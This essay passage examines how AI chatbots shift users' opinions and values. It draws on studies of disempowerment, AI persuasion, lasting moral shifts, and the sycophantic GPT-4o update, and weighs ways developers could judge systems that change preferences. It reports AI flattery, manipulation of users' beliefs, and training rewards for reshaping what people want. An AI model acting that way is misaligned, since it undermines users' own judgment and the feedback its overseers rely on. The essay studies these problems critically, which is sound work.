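The classifier's methods may exaggerate this contrast. It often identified unwanted actions by the user's regret, so low ratings were likely. It also counted grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" as signs of a false belief, and people who make such remarks seldom give a thumbs-down. This objection applies less to the finding about potential harm. But users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated more cautious answers to the same questions.

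Ordinary training does not necessarily make chatbots more harmful. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, software that predicts which answers people will prefer and that developers use to score a chatbot during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. This did not change the share of harmful answers much. The preference model therefore did not seem to favor harmful answers as users did, but it gave little protection against them.

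Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their own values, and that even a well-meaning AI system should not substitute its values for theirs. A perfectionist could object that a cruel person may be true to his own values. By Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment, a chatbot that shamed him into kindness might disempower him, while one that helped him be cruel might not. (Their study excluded users with malicious intent.) Their results therefore show how often Claude threatened people's ability to live by their own values, not how often it made their lives worse.

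### From opinions to values

AI systems can change people's opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose the topic, researched it in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000.

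The AI system's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. This makes the result less worrying than it sounds, since learning facts is often a good reason to change one's mind. But many facts can still mislead if they all support one side, as in the hill schoolbook, which had twelve pages on incomes and one line on the canings.

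A person can change her opinion about a tax without changing what she cares about. Fewer experiments measure values than opinions, and recent findings differ on how long the effects last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared a control group with people whose moral views a chatbot pushed in a stricter or a more lenient direction. The shifts were still there 14 days later. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models moved people's priorities towards personal concerns, but only temporarily.

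The two results may be compatible, because a deliberate attempt to change someone's moral views could easily have a more lasting effect than ordinary use. Two weeks is also short compared with a childhood in the hill schools, and a stricter judgment about particular acts need not reflect a deeper change in what a person lives for. Nobody yet knows what years of daily conversation with a chatbot do to people's values, and by the time researchers can find out, they may have trouble finding people who have never used one to serve as a comparison.

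### Four ways to choose a better standard

Developers could judge a system by people's earlier preferences, ask people to judge it later or outside its influence, limit how far it may influence them, or replace preferences with agreed rules. Carroll and colleagues tested versions of the first three on Bob, Diana and Derek, a character adapted from Parfit. Derek wants most of all to be a poet, although he would be unhappy as one, and his AI assistant could push him into it. The table shows the best strategy under each of several standards.

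| Standard | Bob | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the start | Leave him alone | Leave her alone | Push him into poetry |
| Preferences at the end | Convert him | Nudge her | Push him into poetry until the last step |
| Preferences the person would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Leave her alone | Push him into poetry |
| Act only if every version of the person prefers it to doing nothing | Leave him alone | Leave her alone | Leave him alone |

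#### Earlier preferences

Using earlier preferences removes the reward for converting Bob, but it also blocks legitimate learning. If a pupil at seven would rather talk about goats than learn to read, a tutor that always served the preferences she had at that age would never teach her to read. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the views of a man who endorses his own unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those habits even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

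Measuring people's preferences again every few months would help only if the system had not yet influenced them. Derek's case also shows that a fixed standard does not stop a system from changing people. An assistant scored by his original ambition is rewarded for making him a poet, after which he would rate his life at −10 at every step.

An adult can also ask for a restriction and then reject it. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later orders it to help her buy some. She gave the first instruction for this very situation, but she may also have good reasons for changing her mind. A developer who always enforces the first instruction treats her as a child when she changes her mind.

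#### Later or independent judgment

After the failed GPT-4o update, OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help where the influence wears off or people soon see the consequences. For example, a woman may like an angry message at midnight, send it, and regret it by breakfast.

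Waiting to ask people for their verdict does not help if the influence lasts. The moral shifts that Teng and colleagues measured would still have shown up in a follow-up survey two weeks later. A company that trained on delayed ratings might even favour chatbots with lasting influence.

A company could instead ask people outside the system's influence. The hill ministry had to look across the border for such people, but a company can create a comparison group by paying randomly chosen people to go without the chatbot for six months. It could then ask this group and people who kept using the chatbot to judge the same anonymised conversations. If 70 per cent of users but only 40 per cent of the others approved of the chatbot's advice, the difference would suggest that using it had changed people's standards.

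A difference between the judgments of people who have used the company's chatbot and people who never have would not show which group was right. The users might have learned something, as literate people know things about reading that illiterate people do not. If the company always sided with the non-users, it would give up the chance for the chatbot to improve anyone's judgment. The comparison also becomes less useful as AI spreads, because people who avoid a chatbot still talk to friends who use it.

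#### Restrictions on influence

Carroll and colleagues propose that a system should act only if every version of the person it could produce would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. This protects Bob, but any single version can block an action, so a tired Diana can prevent the exercise she would later welcome. They accept that in many settings a system following this rule could not act at all.

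Sometimes it is not clear what doing nothing would mean. A video site has to put something at the top of the page, and whatever it chooses will influence people. An AI tutor or therapist that changed nobody would be useless.

Developers could instead restrict the means of influence, for example by forbidding flattery and lies. That would probably have prevented much of what went wrong with GPT-4o, but it would leave most of the persuasive power that comes from supplying information rapidly. The experiments suggest that limiting speed and message length would reduce that power. Such limits would also make the system less useful to people who want a quick, thorough answer, so they make more sense for political persuasion than for help with tax forms.

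#### Agreed norms

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, proposes replacing preferences as the target of AI alignment. They argue that adding up what everybody wants hides disagreements about values. They would prefer many AI systems, each following norms people have agreed on for its role.

This could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. People might agree to let a personal trainer nudge its clients to exercise, because they hired it for that, but not to let a video site turn viewers into conspiracy theorists. They might also let a literature tutor teach a pupil to love poetry, but not let a shopping assistant teach her to love handbags. People could still change their minds, and nobody would have to decide which version of a person had the true preferences.

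Norms work only as well as the tests used to enforce them. OpenAI's written guidelines already discouraged flattery when it released the flattering GPT-4o update. A majority might also agree to norms that suit most users but leave a vulnerable 2 per cent at risk. Under Scanlon's test, those users could reject such norms, since a slightly more pleasant chatbot for everyone else would hardly outweigh their complaint.

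*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that once preferences can change, no technical method can settle what an AI system should do without an assumption about which preferences count. Agreement on norms does not remove this difficulty, because AI systems can influence the people who agree. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* holds that a system can lack legitimacy, however good its results, if the people subject to it do not regard its rule as rightful. A chatbot that talks to them every day might persuade them that its rule is rightful, but Williams's Critical Theory Principle would discount acceptance produced this way.

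People could agree on the norms before a company releases a system, when it has not yet influenced them. But they would then know little about what the system does, and norms that nobody could revise would freeze one generation's judgment, just as relying on earlier preferences freezes one person's. Setting a date to revise the norms would help, especially if the revisers included people who had not used the system but could see records of how it had treated its users.
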